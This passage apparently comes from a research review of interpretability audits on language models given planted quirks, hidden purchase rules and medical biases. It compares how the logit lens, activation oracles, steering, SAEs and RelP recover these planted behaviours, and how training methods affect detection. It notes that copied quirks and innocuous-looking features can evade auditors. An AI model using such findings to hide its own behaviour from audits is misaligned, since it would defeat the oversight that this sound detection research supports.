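The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, nearly always within 6 percentage points of a reference model's rate. This is a close match for submarines but a loose one for Italian food. The OLMo models favoured Italian food in 9.2% to 14.5% of answers, up from 3.0% before training, so the largest increase was nearly twice the smallest.

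The researchers then tried an activation oracle, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. With steering, they looked for changes in the model's answers. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. In the main tests, they applied all four methods to the difference between the trained model's activations and those of the model it came from.

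Unlike Pando, this study scores its methods on different scales. The oracle's score is the percentage of judgements in which another language model identified the quirk, steering gets a rating from 1 to 5, and the lenses get the total probability of tokens related to the quirk. The study can therefore show how each method's results change with training, but not which method is best.

The changes can be very large. These are logit-lens scores for the OLMo models with the submarine quirk:

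| Training technique | Answers showing the quirk | Second-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the original DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Later DPO, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Later DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

In the last layer, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, although the model with the lowest score shows the quirk most often. The model that is easiest to read in the last layer is the hardest to read in the layer before it.

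The ranking of the training techniques also changed with the quirk, the interpretability method and the original model. Most consistently, quirks added during the original DPO were among the hardest to find with oracles and steering. Mixing in unrelated data, which researchers had expected to make quirks harder to find, substantially lowered oracle accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

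Shuffling the training data had little effect, so chance in training probably doesn't explain these differences. But Szablewski and colleagues checked this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to find with most methods, so scores had little room to vary.

They also trained 96 models on answers generated by models that already had a quirk. Oracles identified the quirk in these copies 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly, even though the researchers had matched each copy to its source on how often it showed the quirk. This may be because direct training uses data written in an unnatural style, which leaves recognisable traces, while the copies learn from ordinary-sounding answers.

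### Retraining the same rules

Wang and colleagues suspected that some model organisms represent ordinary models poorly because the training damages them. They measured general knowledge, chat quality and how closely a model's written reasoning and activations resemble those of the original. The 80 car-purchase models trained without explanations scored 85.7% as high as the original Gemma on chat quality. A language model could also usually distinguish their reasoning on maths problems from the original's. Wang and colleagues then used DPO to train 80 new models on the same rules, and these stayed much closer to the original.

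Retraining changed how well some tools worked. For one depth-3 rule, accuracy with the logit lens rose from 0.56 to 0.76. GPT-5.1 usually inferred a rule about price alone from the lens's output on the original model. In the retrained model, "BMW" appeared near the top of the token lists for most cars that the model rejected because of their brand, and GPT-5.1 usually inferred a rule with both brand and price. Wang and colleagues selected this case as an illustration, but the pattern also held across the 80 pairs, where changes in the four measures explained 25% of the variation in how the logit lens's accuracy changed, beyond the effect of depth. The link was weaker for circuit tracing and disappeared when they left out any one of certain models. For the other tools, no link remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

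Among the original models, every tool did better on those that had kept more of their abilities, because the rules differed in difficulty. Simple rules are easier to recover, and training a model to follow them does less damage. Some rules were simpler because the trees' answers are random, so a tree can give the same answer on both sides of a question and depend on fewer fields. A single field was enough to reproduce the decisions of 10 of the 20 depth-2 trees on the cars tested. The baseline also did better on the models that had kept more of their abilities, even though it sees only ten correctly labelled examples and can't be affected by a model's chat quality. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for rule difficulty, the link between kept abilities and tool performance disappeared.

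The same measures cast doubt on one of Zhong and colleagues' checks. To see whether narrow training had put SAEs and circuit tracing at a disadvantage, they mixed general text into the training data, and found no clear benefit. But in the mixed models that Wang and colleagues examined, chat quality was 19% to 38% below the original Gemma's, and worse than in most of the unmixed models, so mixing didn't produce the undamaged models that the check needed. With web text mixed in, the logit lens beat the baseline by 4.4 points, although this was on only 60 models and could be chance.

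Wang and colleagues also reanalysed 19 of the submarine, cake and Italian-food models and found that the logit lens revealed more about a quirk in models with better general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). They applied the lens to the trained model's activations without subtracting the original model's. The evidence is weak because the scores are tiny. In the submarine family they range from 0.00016 to 0.00087, and they come from a layer where Szablewski and colleagues had found this kind of reading no better than noise.

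Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in 163 medical models based on Llama-3.1-8B. A language model acting as an auditor questioned each one and tried to describe its bias. SAE features, the Jacobian lens and steering all helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. In one case, steering made the medical model mention lithium, which wasn't in the patient's notes. The auditor then investigated a supposed lithium bias and never tested age. The most useful tool therefore also depends on which bias researchers planted.

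### From planted rules to ordinary models

Zhong and colleagues argue that their negative results carry over to harder cases, because methods that struggle with a simple rule in a small model are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This assumes that planted rules are easier to find than natural ones in every respect. But the logit lens improved on some models when only the training changed, so a tool can fail for reasons that may not apply to an ordinary model. Success may not carry over either, since the oracles' lower accuracy on the copies suggests that direct training can make a behaviour easier to find.

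The form of the rule matters too. Pando's rules depend on a few named fields, and RelP scores those fields, so its output is close to the answer. If the hidden behaviour were flattery, there might be no field to highlight, and a feature labelled "praise" might be more useful than any heatmap. Pando can't test this, because all its rules have the same form.

The two studies of training give different advice on building better tests. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models trained in many ways, including copies. Wang and colleagues recommend training with DPO, checking the model for damage, and then moving its weights partway back towards the original model's. Testing many kinds of model seems safer for ranking methods, because nobody knows which kind most resembles a model that picked up a behaviour during ordinary training. If a ranking changes between kinds, there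 is little reason to expect it to hold for an ordinary model.

The results are a good reason for an auditor to try RelP first when a decision may depend on a few identifiable parts of the input. But innocuous-looking SAE features aren't enough to clear a model, because models that were following a hidden rule had them too.
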